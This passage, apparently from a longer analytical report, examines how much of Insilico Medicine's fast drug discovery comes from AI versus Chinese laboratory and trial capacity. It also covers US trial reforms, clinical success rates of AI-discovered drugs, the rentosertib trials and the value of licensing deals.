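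The percentage could mean two things. If the work goes 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, the 66 months become 39 to 44, of which the search takes 27 to 32. That range includes Zhavoronkov's figure of 30. If the time itself falls by 50 to 70%, the search takes only eight to 21 months, and some conventional Chinese firms would already be about as fast as Insilico. With a Chinese search of 21 months, AI would account for only eight of the 41 months saved, or 20%.

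Both calculations assume that IND-enabling studies take as long in China as elsewhere, so they are only a rough check. Mondaq's *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer To Advance US Clinical Research Leadership* (2026) also gives 50% to 70%, but the range most likely comes from McKinsey.

How long the work takes also depends on the kind of target. Fangning Zhang of McKinsey said that Chinese companies have sped up discovery "at least for established mechanisms of action", meaning drugs that work the same way as existing ones. Zhavoronkov's 54 months is for a new target. If his 30 months is for familiar targets, part of the two-year difference he credits to China comes from choosing easier projects.

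An outdated Western figure would also exaggerate China's contribution. Insilico has sometimes put the conventional search at as little as three years. With that figure, China accounts for only six of the 23 months saved, or 26%, and AI for the other 17. Even if China's savings are always counted first, its share can range from about a quarter to four-fifths, depending on the estimates used.

### Why laboratory work goes faster in China

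China's advantage in laboratory work took decades to build. Zhavoronkov described this history at a webinar covered in Cure's *Insilico’s Founder on the US Biotech Edge China Still Can’t Copy* (2026). From the late 1990s, Chinese companies took on chemical synthesis that Western laboratories preferred to outsource. By the mid-2010s they were developing their own versions of proven drugs, and a downturn between 2020 and 2023 pushed them to license drugs to foreign firms. As a result, a company starting a project in Shanghai today can hire experienced contract research organisations (CROs) for nearly every step.

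Insilico Medicine depends on outside contractors, which received $47.1 million, or 58%, of the $81.4 million it spent on research and development in 2025. Labour accounted for another $26.3 million. The contractors' work includes clinical trials and manufacturing as well as discovery, and some of it takes place outside China. But Sami (2025) reported in *AI drug developer Insilico sees advantages to China market* that Insilico makes and tests compounds in China during early discovery.

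One of these contractors, Medicilon, has worked with Insilico since 2021, including on preclinical studies for the cancer drug ISM3412. Medicilon says that combining AI design with its own services sped up the move towards trials, but it sells those services. ISM3412's record is mixed, since the first patient joined a year after regulators cleared the drug.

BioSpace reports that McKinsey attributes China's speed to companies running steps in parallel, many contractors working close together, and a culture that strongly values speed. Working in parallel might mean ordering a larger batch of a promising compound for animal studies before the cell tests have finished. If the compound then fails, the team has wasted the batch, so this makes most sense where chemistry is cheap.

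Low costs can also save time by letting a team make more compounds at once. If discovery work in China costs 20% to 30% as much as in the United States, as BCG estimates, the same budget buys more than three times as many compounds. A conventional team can make them in larger batches and finish in fewer rounds. Insilico gains less from this because it needs only about 70 compounds per candidate. AI and cheap chemistry are partly substitutes, because a team that chooses compounds better doesn't need to make as many. This is a reason to think that AI would save a Western company, which pays more for each compound, more than 17 months.

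Neither shortens the animal studies themselves, although a contractor with free capacity can start them sooner.

China's supply of staff is less of an advantage for companies that need people trained in both AI and drug research. Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, said in Yicai Global's *AI-Driven Drug Development Enters Validation Phase; Talent Competition Intensifies* (2026) that such people remain very hard to find. Insilico trains most of these specialists itself, which takes one to three years, and in 2026 it turned down some partnerships for lack of staff. A recruiter quoted in the article said there were four to five vacancies for every specialist willing to change jobs, and that hiring a project leader can take six to 12 months. The shortage probably limits how many programmes Insilico can run more than it slows each one.

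### AI companies elsewhere

A proper test would compare four groups of drug programmes, with and without AI, in China and elsewhere. Zhavoronkov gives figures for three of these groups, and only the 13-month figure comes from a company's own programmes.

| | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 54 months | 30 months |
| With AI | 23 to 37 months, by calculation | 13 months |

A few Western AI companies have announced times that could supply the missing figure. The British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said in 2020 that they had completed the early research on a psychiatric drug in less than 12 months. They compared this with a conventional average of 4.5 years, which Insilico also uses as its baseline. The American company Recursion said in 2024 that it had taken a cancer drug from target identification to IND-enabling studies in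 under 18 months. Both times are shorter than the calculated 23 months. If they were typical, working in China would save little time beyond what AI saves.

They probably aren't typical, because companies announce their quickest projects, and Exscientia's drug acted on a well-known target. A company's contractors may also work in a different country from the company itself. According to the BioSpace opinion article *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* (2026), nearly 80% of American biopharma companies have contracts with manufacturers that are in China or Chinese-owned. That figure is for manufacturing, but many of the same companies may also buy research in China. If so, some of the work counted in the "outside China" column was done in China, and Zhavoronkov's 54 months may already include some work by Chinese contractors.

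Yicai Global reports that AI can cut the time between target discovery and a candidate from four and a half years to under two. If most AI companies in China take nearly two years, AI saves them only a little over six months compared with Zhavoronkov's figure of 30 months, and Insilico is unusually fast even among its peers. But "under two years" could include Insilico's 13 months, and the article does not tie the figure to particular programmes.

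Ren told Yicai that AI lets Insilico double its number of candidates on the same budget. This is about cost rather than time, but a doubling is close to the 2.3-fold difference between Zhavoronkov's 30 months and 13, and well below the 4.2-fold difference between 54 months and 13. This suggests that AI's own contribution is closer to a doubling than to the fourfold improvement in the headline comparison.

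Conventional Chinese firms are the hardest group to check, because there seems to be no public dataset showing when each of their searches began and when it produced a candidate. Some other figures don't measure the search. For example, PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) cites an industry estimate that companies can save 12 to 18 months around the first human trial, which comes after the search is over.

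### The Abu Dhabi pilot

Insilico's pilot in Abu Dhabi was meant to show that its AI could work almost anywhere. In May 2025 the company gave an entire cancer programme to four of the roughly 60 specialists at its centre in Masdar City. The Arabian Business article *Inside Insilico's bid to create the UAE's first homegrown cancer drug* describes the team as two computational chemists, a medicinal chemist and a translational biologist, who connects laboratory findings to patients. Zhavoronkov said the pilot, which Insilico paid for itself, would prove that any Gulf country with cloud computing, automated laboratories and local talent could create world-class drugs.

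The team was to look for "synthetic lethality", in which a tumour that has lost one gene dies when a drug blocks a second protein that healthy cells can do without. It wanted a target that was only moderately new and already supported by genetic evidence, and chose PRMT5, an enzyme that becomes a weak point in tumours missing the MTAP gene. According to Insilico Medicine, its Chemistry42 software has more than 40 models for designing molecules, and the team screened 90 of the molecules it produced. The company and the Emirates Drug Establishment jointly announced the candidate, ISM0387, on 23 April 2026, less than 12 months after the pilot began.

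The original plan allowed 18 months for a complete preclinical package, so the team may have finished more than six months early. But the two times aren't comparable if that package included the IND-enabling studies, which are done after a candidate is chosen.

Besides the published inhibitor structures and Insilico's previous PRMT5 candidate, ISM1745, the team had help from the company's earlier work on ISM3412, a drug that exploits the same weakness in tumours. According to Insilico Medicine, ISM3412 weakens PRMT5 indirectly by reducing the supply of a molecule the enzyme needs to work. Insilico had therefore approached PRMT5 in two ways before the pilot started, and it probably had suitable cell tests and animal models ready.

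Where the laboratory work took place matters more for the comparison with China. Insilico Medicine's announcement calls the discovery process "local". This could be true of choosing the target, designing the molecules and deciding which ones to make, even if chemists elsewhere made them. Four people, two of them computational chemists, could hardly have made and tested 90 compounds and run the animal studies in under a year. Others must have done much of the work, most likely in China, where Insilico usually makes its compounds. According to Cure, the company normally does its research in Montreal, its work on models in Abu Dhabi and its testing across Greater China. This account of who did the work and where is an inference, and some of the tests may have taken place in the Emirates.

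Insilico's second candidate from Abu Dhabi, the pain drug ISM9528, supports it. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi lab advances AI search for non-opioid painkillers* (2026) reports that the company shared the research with Hong Kong and describes Abu Dhabi as "a small slice of the process". The article also repeats Insilico's statement that it discovered and validated the drug in about a year, but the company's own remarks imply 20 to 28 months.

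Zhavoronkov told Semafor that computing is cheap in Abu Dhabi, but that a typical drug programme uses less than three weeks of it. Three weeks is about 5% of 13 months, so cheaper or faster computers can barely change the schedule, and the location of the laboratories affects it much more.

Zhavoronkov made the same point on Insilico Medicine's August earnings call. He said that large AI laboratories without a base in China, and without contractors there to test their ideas quickly, "will not be able to catch up soon". This is hard to reconcile with what he said when the pilot began, unless the Abu Dhabi team used Insilico's Chinese laboratories. If it did, ISM0387 relied on both AI and China, like the company's other programmes. It would show that decision-makers can work far from the laboratory, but it wouldn't be a test of AI without China.

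He had commercial reasons for both statements. In 2025 Insilico hoped to set up similar small teams across the Gulf, and in 2026 he was explaining to investors why richer AI companies would not overtake it. He also said on the August call that few companies in China had mastered drug discovery as a whole. In his view, then, a company needs both AI and China to get most of the benefit. This is plausible, but Exscientia's 12 months is evidence against it if the company did not rely on Chinese laboratories.

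### From candidate to market

China may save more time after the search than during it. Reuters put the time from candidate to market at five to seven years in China and at least eight to ten in the West, a difference of three years at both ends of the range. Adding those 36 months to the 41 saved in the search gives a total of 77. AI accounts for 17 of them (22%) if China's effect is counted first, and 31 (40%) if AI's is. By these figures, China has the larger share of the time saved over the whole route to an approved drug, whichever is counted first.

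Most trials of Insilico's drug rentosertib have taken place in China, yet its Phase III results are due about eight to nine years after the company named it as a candidate, and a regulator must then review them. The range of five to seven years may still hold for cancer drugs and others that need shorter trials.

The official review of trial applications explains little of China's advantage over the United States. China's regulator now offers a 30-working-day review for eligible innovative drugs, down from 60, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026). Thirty working days is six weeks, still longer than the standard American review of 30 calendar days. The older limit of 60 working days, about 12 weeks, matches the three months that Insilico's cancer drug ISM8207 waited in 2023. The new procedure would have saved about six weeks of the drug's 26 months between nomination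 and first trial.

The larger difference comes after the regulator clears a trial. In the United States, ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add 13 months before the first patient enrols, according to Mondaq's overview of the American reforms. China requires applicants to start their trials within 12 weeks. The ISM8207 trial began nine months after clearance, so it would have missed that deadline.

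China's size also makes patients easier to find. BioCentury's *Speed of China’s early clinical trials raises bar for Western biotechs* (2025) names faster recruitment as the biggest factor in the speed of the country's early trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said that Chinese sites can enrol patients two to three times as fast as American ones, partly because more of their patients have not been treated before. Zhavoronkov also credits apps such as WeChat, which let companies reach more than a billion people.

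Faster enrolment speeds up a trial by a smaller factor than it speeds up enrolment. If a trial takes a year to enrol its patients and treats the last of them for another year, it lasts 24 months. Enrolling three times as fast cuts it to 16 months, which makes the whole trial 1.5 times as fast. This is about the ratio between Reuters' Western and Chinese ranges.

Alexandre de Germay, Pfizer's chief international commercial officer, made the much stronger claim in June 2026 that clinical development could go three times as fast in China as in Europe, at roughly half the cost, according to The Straits Times' *China outpacing Europe in drug innovation and development*. The three trial phases take 78 months in the 2010 model, so at three times the speed they would take 26. Rentosertib's Phase III trial alone will last at least 28 months from its first patient to its results. De Germay was speaking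 at an industry lobby group's event about Europe's competitiveness, where a large gap helps the case for reform. He compared China with Europe, so his claim can't be applied to the United States or the West as a whole.

Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, gave an even higher figure in November, saying Chinese companies work at three to four times the speed and half the cost. He calls AI the most powerful tool for matching them in BioSpace's *In China’s shadow, Pfizer CEO calls for AI savings*. Bourla wants AI to offset China's advantages, while Zhavoronkov wants to combine AI with them. If AI can replace much of what China offers, Western drugmakers have more to gain from it than Chinese ones.

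Insilico has often run its first human trials outside China. It tested rentosertib first in New Zealand and garutadustat, the bowel drug, in Australia. In 2026 it did the same with ISM8969, the Parkinson's drug, and Ren told investors in August that he hoped to start enrolling in China in early 2027. Mondaq reports that companies in Australia can give the first dose within five to six weeks, without a regulator reviewing the data beforehand, and can claim a 43.5% tax rebate on research. For small trials in healthy volunteers, Australia seems to suit Insilico at least as well as China.

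China's regulator may have helped the company more in later trials. Ren told investors that the regulator allowed rentosertib to go straight from Phase IIa to Phase III because the early results were so good, which spared Insilico a Phase IIb trial. That could easily have saved a year or more, though another regulator might have done the same.

### Using Chinese results abroad

Trials in China bring a drug to Chinese patients sooner, but they may not be enough for American approval. BioSpace reports that the FDA wants at least 20% of the testing done in the United States. The agency rejected sintilimab, a cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, and more recently turned down a new use for Roche's lymphoma drug Columvi because the American data were weak. Pfizer's chief oncology officer told Reuters that the company enrols at least 20% of the patients in its late-stage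 studies in the United States.

Data from first trials in China or Australia can generally support a later American application, and are easier to use this way than data from later trials. A company can therefore start in the quicker country and add American patients afterwards. This preserves most of the time saved in Phase I but much less of the time saved in Phase III.

Insilico Medicine appears to plan separate late-stage trials of rentosertib in the United States and China. It set aside HK$494 million from its Hong Kong listing for the American trial and HK$390 million for the Chinese one, and had spent none of either sum by the end of 2025. The American trial would probably finish well after the Chinese one, so patients in the United States would gain little from China's faster trials.

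A US House of Representatives committee has floated a ban on using data generated in China to support IND applications, according to the opinion article in BioSpace. If the ban covered animal studies as well as human trials, Insilico might have to repeat its IND-enabling studies elsewhere before testing a drug in the United States. Those studies usually take nine to 12 months, up to half of the two years that Zhavoronkov says China saves. The BIOSECURE Act, which restricts the use of some Chinese contractors, gives companies several years to end their contracts.

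This could hurt Insilico, whose largest deal by potential value is with an American drugmaker, Eli Lilly. A buyer that can't use the Chinese safety data would have to pay for new studies and would probably offer less for the molecule.

### The American response

In 2010 China ran less than 8% of the world's clinical trials, and by 2024 it had 39% of those registered. It overtook the United States in Phase I trials in 2021. On 22 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services launched Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms intended to make US trials faster and bring early trials back to the United States. Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials* reports that the FDA wants to cut six to 12 months from the Phase I schedule.

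The main new element is a faster route to IND clearance, which the FDA set out in August in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). A qualified research institution, such as an academic medical centre or a CRO, advises the drugmaker on each part of the application. The drugmaker can submit the animal data, manufacturing information and trial plan separately and get the FDA's comments on each. The agency still takes up to 30 days to review the full application, but it should have dealt with most problems by then. At present, companies can wait up to 60 days just for a meeting before they apply, and some run unnecessary tests because they misunderstand the requirements.

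The other measures include clearer rules on how much manufacturing work a first trial needs, more use of computer models to choose doses, less reliance on animal tests, and a call centre for company questions. The FDA has also proposed halving its fee for reviewing a new drug, a saving of about $2.3 million, if the company starts a Phase I trial in the United States after 1 October 2027. The saving is small compared with the cost of developing a drug, but it could influence where a company with little money runs its first trial.

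Former FDA officials doubt that this will be enough. Harpreet Singh, who used to direct one of the agency's cancer divisions, said in BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out* that most delays in early trials happen at the hospitals and clinics that run them. This is consistent with the estimate of 13 months for ethics approval, contracts and other requirements. It also fits Insilico's experience, since its American trial of rentosertib treated its first patient about eight months after clearance. The National Institutes of Health plans to reform the ethics reviews, which could save more time than a quicker application, but in June it had not yet asked for public comments.

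The FDA formally launched the pilot on 15 September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In November its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, described significant public interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. If the reforms save the full six to 12 months, they would close between a sixth and a third of the three-year gap in Reuters' figures. They won't change the 13 months, because they apply only after a company has its candidate. Insilico's pain drug should be ready for an IND application in the second quarter of 2027, early enough to help show whether companies are returning to the US. However, Zhavoronkov has told Semafor that the drug's trials may take place in Australia.

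## Whether faster discovery yields drugs that work

A 13-month search helps patients only if the resulting drugs work, and only human trials can show that. The success rates quoted for AI-discovered drugs usually come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues at the consultancy BCG. The paper reports that 80% to 90% of these drugs succeeded in Phase I, far above the usual rate, and about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is typical.

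### Success rates across AI companies

Those percentages come from very few drugs. According to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Only 24 had a Phase I result and ten had a Phase II result. The historical rates in the table come from another review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

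| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that succeeded | 21 of 24 | 4 of 10 |
| Success rate | 87.5% | 40% |
| True rates that fit the count (95% confidence interval) | 68% to 97% | 12% to 74% |
| Historical rate | 40% to 65% | About 40% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the Phase I result. If the true success rate were 65%, at least 21 of 24 drugs would succeed only about 1% of the time. The Phase II result is much less informative. Even if AI had raised the true success rate to 60%, a sample of ten drugs would show four or fewer successes about one time in six. The observed 40% rate therefore doesn't establish that AI makes no difference in Phase II, though people often quote it as if it did.

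Jayatunga and colleagues also used a broad definition of an AI-discovered drug. It included new small molecules like Insilico's, biological drugs, vaccines, existing drugs that AI had suggested new uses for, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. A drug that people already take for another disease has passed safety tests, so it should do well in Phase I whether or not AI suggested the new use. But about half the studies were in cancer, where drugs fail more often than average, and this may have lowered the success rates.

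*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI-derived programmes deal with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are already less likely. Insilico's pipeline has the same bias towards familiar targets.

The success rate also depends on how analysts treat drugs that companies drop for business reasons. For example, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that development of DSP-1181, the psychiatric drug that Exscientia and its partner found in under 12 months, ended after Phase I even though the drug looked safe. It would count as a success if the drug only had to be tolerated, but not under a stricter test that required it to go on to Phase II. If three of the 21 successes were cases like this, the rate under the stricter test would be 75%.

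The counts suggest that the analysis did not ignore many dropped drugs or count them as successes. Of the 75 drugs, 67 were still in trials in 2023, so eight had left. That is close to the nine failures in the analysis, three in Phase I and six in Phase II, and the numbers can differ because a drug can fail one trial and stay in another. If many dropped drugs had been missed or miscounted, more than nine should have left. The unfinished drugs are a bigger source of uncertainty, because 51 of the 75 had no Phase I result and could still move the success rate in either direction.

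Results plausibly differ between the phases because, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase I results depend mainly on the molecule, while Phase II results depend on whether acting on the target helps patients. Software that designs better molecules can improve Phase I results without making a badly chosen target any more likely to help patients.

A newer analysis by the data company IQVIA found a similar pattern. It compared AI-enabled programmes at small biotech companies with non-AI programmes at similar companies. Roland reports that over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group, while the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. This is better evidence than the 2024 paper because IQVIA verified that each programme had really used AI and had a proper comparison group. The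 sample is still fairly small, and too few drugs have completed Phase III to compare.

Equal success in Phase II is encouraging. As Roland points out, if AI only helped weak drugs through Phase I, those drugs would fail in Phase II and lower the success rate there. In the 2010 model of drug development, 54% of drugs succeed in Phase I, and 8.6 drugs must enter trials for each approval. Raising the Phase I success rate to 75% reduces that number to 6.2. A company still has to run as many Phase II and Phase III trials per approval as before, and those cost far more than Phase I. ProMarket reports that BCG also judged the net effect positive but modest, assuming that AI drugs do no better than others in Phase III.

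The research firm PitchBook is more optimistic, predicting that AI will help "nearly double" the success rate of IND applications, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But PitchBook's Phase I figure is the same 80% to 90%, so it probably relies on the same 24 drugs.

### Results at other companies

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to drugmakers. Takeda's zasocitinib may be the closest to approval. It beat an approved drug in a Phase III psoriasis trial in June 2026, and Takeda expects to submit it to the FDA this financial year.

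People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. IntuitionLabs traces it to work that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016, on a target that was already well established. Their software calculated from physics how tightly a molecule would bind, rather than learning patterns from data. If zasocitinib does count, AI has already produced a Phase III success, but the drug took about ten years to reach that point, so it is a poor example of speed.

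Other companies have had setbacks. IntuitionLabs and the review *AI in Drug Discovery* describe four:

- Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.
- Recursion reported limited efficacy for REC-994, which contributed to a restructuring of its pipeline.
- Exscientia ended a programme against the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect.
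- BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug did not work.

Exscientia's problem was the target, which a better molecule would not have fixed, while the deaths in Schrödinger's trial raised a safety question. Conventional drugmakers have both kinds of failure, and a list of well-known cases isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Insilico's record is too short to add much evidence. In August 2026 the company had one drug in Phase III, one in Phase II and eight Phase I trials under way.

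### Rentosertib's trial in 71 patients

Insilico's strongest clinical evidence is the Phase IIa trial of rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring, which Xu, Ren and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient received. About half the patients also took a standard drug, either nintedanib or pirfenidone.

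The main purpose was to test safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the results for each group.

| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's scientists describe the rate of serious events as low in every group. That understates the rate at the 60 mg once-daily dose, where 39% of patients had one, compared with 18% on placebo. The difference could be chance. If the drug had no effect on serious events, at least seven of the ten patients who had them in those two groups would be in the drug group about 15% of the time. But liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often made patients stop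 treatment, so doctors will need to monitor the liver closely in a longer trial.

The result that attracted attention was the change in forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. FVC falls as the lungs scar. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval, 10.9 to 185.9 mL), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval, a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL).

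What matters is the difference between the groups, which is 118.7 mL. Each group's margin of error is half the width of its interval, and a rough margin for the difference comes from combining the two:

118.7 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 mL

The true effect over 12 weeks could therefore range from a loss of about 11 mL to a gain of about 249 mL. This interval isn't adjusted for differences between patients, but it is clearly wide. The trial also tested three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look effective by chance. Before Phase III had begun, Zhavoronkov told Drug Discovery News that rentosertib was a case study in AI's potential to produce compounds "with real clinical benefits", but the data show only that a benefit is likely.

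A few unusual readings can also change the averages in groups this small. Two patients' FVC differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, so their true starting points are uncertain. One of them was on placebo, and a 600 mL error in one of that group's 17 patients would move its average by 35 mL, more than the decline reported for placebo. *AI Meets IPF* also gives an analysis without these two patients.

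Blood tests provide some support for the drug. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most at 60 mg once a day, and patients whose levels fell further tended to have better FVC results. These results are consistent with rentosertib reducing scarring, although the researchers treated the measurements as exploratory. Measures of coughing improved at the same dose, but the overall quality-of-life data were inconclusive.

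Earlier drugs for this disease are a reason for caution. Ziritaxestat also slowed the loss of FVC in a 12-week Phase IIa trial of 23 patients, then failed in two large Phase III trials that ended early. Its investigators wrote that the early trial's small size, short duration and limited use of standard drugs might explain the different results, according to the limbic's *Experimental IPF drug disappoints in late-stage trials*. AJMC describes two more drugs, zinpentraxin alfa and pamrevlumab, that did well in Phase II and failed in Phase III. Pamrevlumab's Phase II trial had excluded patients on standard drugs, but its Phase III trial allowed them.

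Many patients in rentosertib's Phase IIa trial were already taking a standard drug, which is one advantage here. The direction of the effect was similar whether or not patients were taking one, but each subgroup had only about nine people per treatment. A trial of this size can pick up common side effects, help choose a dose and justify a larger study. Twelve weeks is too short to tell whether a gain in FVC lasts or patients live longer.

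### The Phase III trial

The larger study began on 9 September 2026, when a patient at Peking Union Medical College Hospital took the first dose. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each patient will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly rate of decline in FVC, and the most important secondary measure is the time until a patient's disease first gets worse. As in Phase IIa, neither patients nor doctors will know who is on the drug.

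If half the patients take the placebo, each group will be about nine times as large as in Phase IIa. That would cut the margin of error to a third, from ±130 mL to about ±43 mL, if patients' results vary as much over a year as they did over 12 weeks. They will probably vary more, but a difference as large as the one in Phase IIa should still be easy to detect.

In its Phase III trial of 1,177 patients, the recently approved drug nerandomilast slowed the decline in FVC but did not clearly lower the combined risk of a sudden worsening, a hospital stay for breathing problems or death. The FDA still approved it, making it the first new drug for the disease in more than ten years, according to ConsultantLive. Rentosertib could therefore be approved on FVC alone if Chinese regulators take a similar view. With about a quarter as many patients, its trial is unlikely to show whether the drug prevents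 deaths.

It also won't show whether rentosertib is better than existing treatments. Zhavoronkov told reporters in July that if the drug outperforms the standard of care and changes the course of the disease, "it's going to be the first and only of its kind" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). A comparison with placebo can show that the drug works, but showing that it outperforms nintedanib or nerandomilast would take a direct comparison.

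Insilico plans to enrol the last patient by November 2028, report first results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it by September 2030. The enrolment target looks achievable. The Phase IIa trial enrolled all its patients within nine months, and at the same rate per centre, the 47 centres would enrol 320 patients in about 19 months, while Insilico has allowed 26. The end of the schedule is tighter, because the last patient would finish treatment in November 2029, only about a month before the results are due.

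A clear success would show that rentosertib slows the disease over a year in Chinese patients. It would also be strong evidence that TNIK, the protein Insilico's software ranked first, plays a role in the disease in people as well as mice. That would be much stronger support for the company's method of finding targets than its tests on old data are.

One drug's Phase III result would be much weaker evidence about AI-discovered drugs in general than about that drug. Suppose someone thinks the Phase III success rate for AI-discovered drugs is equally likely to be 70%, as in the 2010 model, or 85%. One success should raise their confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 55%, and one failure should lower it to 33%. Several more drugs would have to finish Phase III before the results could distinguish between the two rates.

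The outcome will also not show how much time AI saved, because rentosertib would have the same effect on patients if chemists had taken four years to find it. One success would not show that Insilico's other candidates work, since they are different molecules and mostly act on different targets.

### Why a good molecule can still fail

Insilico's two chief executives describe the clinical evidence differently. On the August 2026 earnings call, Zhavoronkov said the company was delivering on its promises of "faster, cheaper, higher-probability-of-success, and more novel drug discovery," according to Insilico's transcript. That same month, Feng Ren told Yicai Global that there was no data on whether AI can drastically improve success rates, because no drug developed entirely with AI had reached the market.

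Ren repeated this in September, telling City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate than conventional ones, mainly because too few had completed late-stage development. He firmly believes that they will eventually do better, because AI adds a data-driven process to human experience. Ren's description fits the evidence better than Zhavoronkov's. Insilico says none of its candidates has failed in the safety studies before human trials, but those studies don't test whether a drug helps patients.

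*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a critique published that August in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, argues that the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of finished trials. Bender, who used the same main title for his 2021 article, led the work, and his co-authors included Scannell and Shaywitz. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) explains the argument, which begins with the finding that evidence of clinically relevant impact is "disappointingly limited".

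AI learns best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Drug research offers these conditions mainly at the start, in the search for ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target. Bender argued in 2021 that a ligand is not yet a drug. According to the new article, public databases contain more than a million known active ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Finding better ligands faster may therefore do little to improve a company's chances of producing a drug.

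Scannell is concerned about how well laboratory tests predict results in patients, which he calls predictive validity. If an experiment is a poor guide to the disease, a model that predicts its results perfectly is also a poor guide. Bender and his co-authors therefore want researchers to judge a model by whether it improves decisions, such as which compound to take forward or whether to drop a weak programme early.

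The point about ligands applies less to Insilico than to companies that sell only software, because Insilico names a candidate only after animal tests. Predictive validity is the harder problem for Insilico. In rentosertib's mouse experiment, treatment began a week after the lungs were damaged, whereas the human disease develops over years, mostly in older people. The experiment gave Insilico a reasonable basis for continuing, but using AI did not make the mice a better model of the human disease.

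Shaywitz also discusses an essay by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro. She divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made its most visible progress in the second task. Koller argues that the industry has become good at making drugs but often aims them at the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

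Koller has a commercial interest in this argument because insitro studies the biology of disease. Shaywitz adds that a drug can fail because too little of it reaches the tissue or because the trial was badly designed. Still, Koller's distinction is useful for judging Insilico. The company's 27 candidates against known targets depend mainly on AI's ability to make molecules. Rentosertib and the pain drug ISM9528 also depend on AI having found the right target, so their trials will test that step, which Koller thinks is the hardest.

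Michael Levitt, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2013, made a similar point in a discussion with Ren that City News Service reported. He said there are good computer models for atoms, electrons and proteins, "but we don't have good computer models for patients". People differ in their genes, their surroundings and the form their disease takes, all of which affect how they respond to a drug.

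Levitt expects this to change, and said he would not be surprised if Phase III results were predictable in five years. That would be 2031, after rentosertib's results are due. Insilico already sells a program that predicts trial outcomes, so it could test the idea now by publishing a forecast for its own Phase III trial.

### What licensing deals show

Trials take years, but Insilico can already point to its deals with other drugmakers, including Eli Lilly, Takeda and Servier. The Insilico Medicine interim report puts the total value of the company's main agreements since 2021 at about $11 billion, including about $7.3 billion from deals announced in 2026.

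There is a fairly good case for treating these deals as evidence of quality, because buyers have their own scientists and can see confidential data. Ren told City News Service that when a company buys an existing candidate, it looks at efficacy, safety, how the body handles the drug and how it differs from rivals. "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people," he said. When a company hires Insilico to start a new project, it judges the software and the scientists instead. Zhavoronkov told investors that drugmakers now approach Insilico because it has delivered on earlier projects, and such repeat business would be hard to win with poor molecules.

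The deals' headline values are much less informative than the fact that experts signed them. Takeda's deal is worth up to $600 million, but Zhavoronkov put the upfront and near-term payments at up to about $60 million. The other $540 million depends on later progress. If a deal like this covered one candidate and the whole $540 million fell due on approval, the buyer should expect to pay about $44 million of it, given the 2010 model's rate of one approval for every 12.4 candidates. A drugmaker could therefore sign a $600 million contract while believing the candidate was no better than average.

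Other AI companies' deals have the same structure. The blogger Dubach reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, received $82.5 million upfront from Eli Lilly and Novartis, less than 3% of the potential total, with about $2.9 billion in possible later payments. Insilico warns in its interim report that it has "no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation".

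Buyers who license a drug before any human trial are also judging it on results from cells and animals, which Bender and Koller consider a weak guide to results in patients. They choose the candidates they like best, so their interest in those isn't evidence about the rest of the pipeline. Large drugmakers presumably choose their own drugs just as carefully, yet in the 2010 model about two-thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II fail there.

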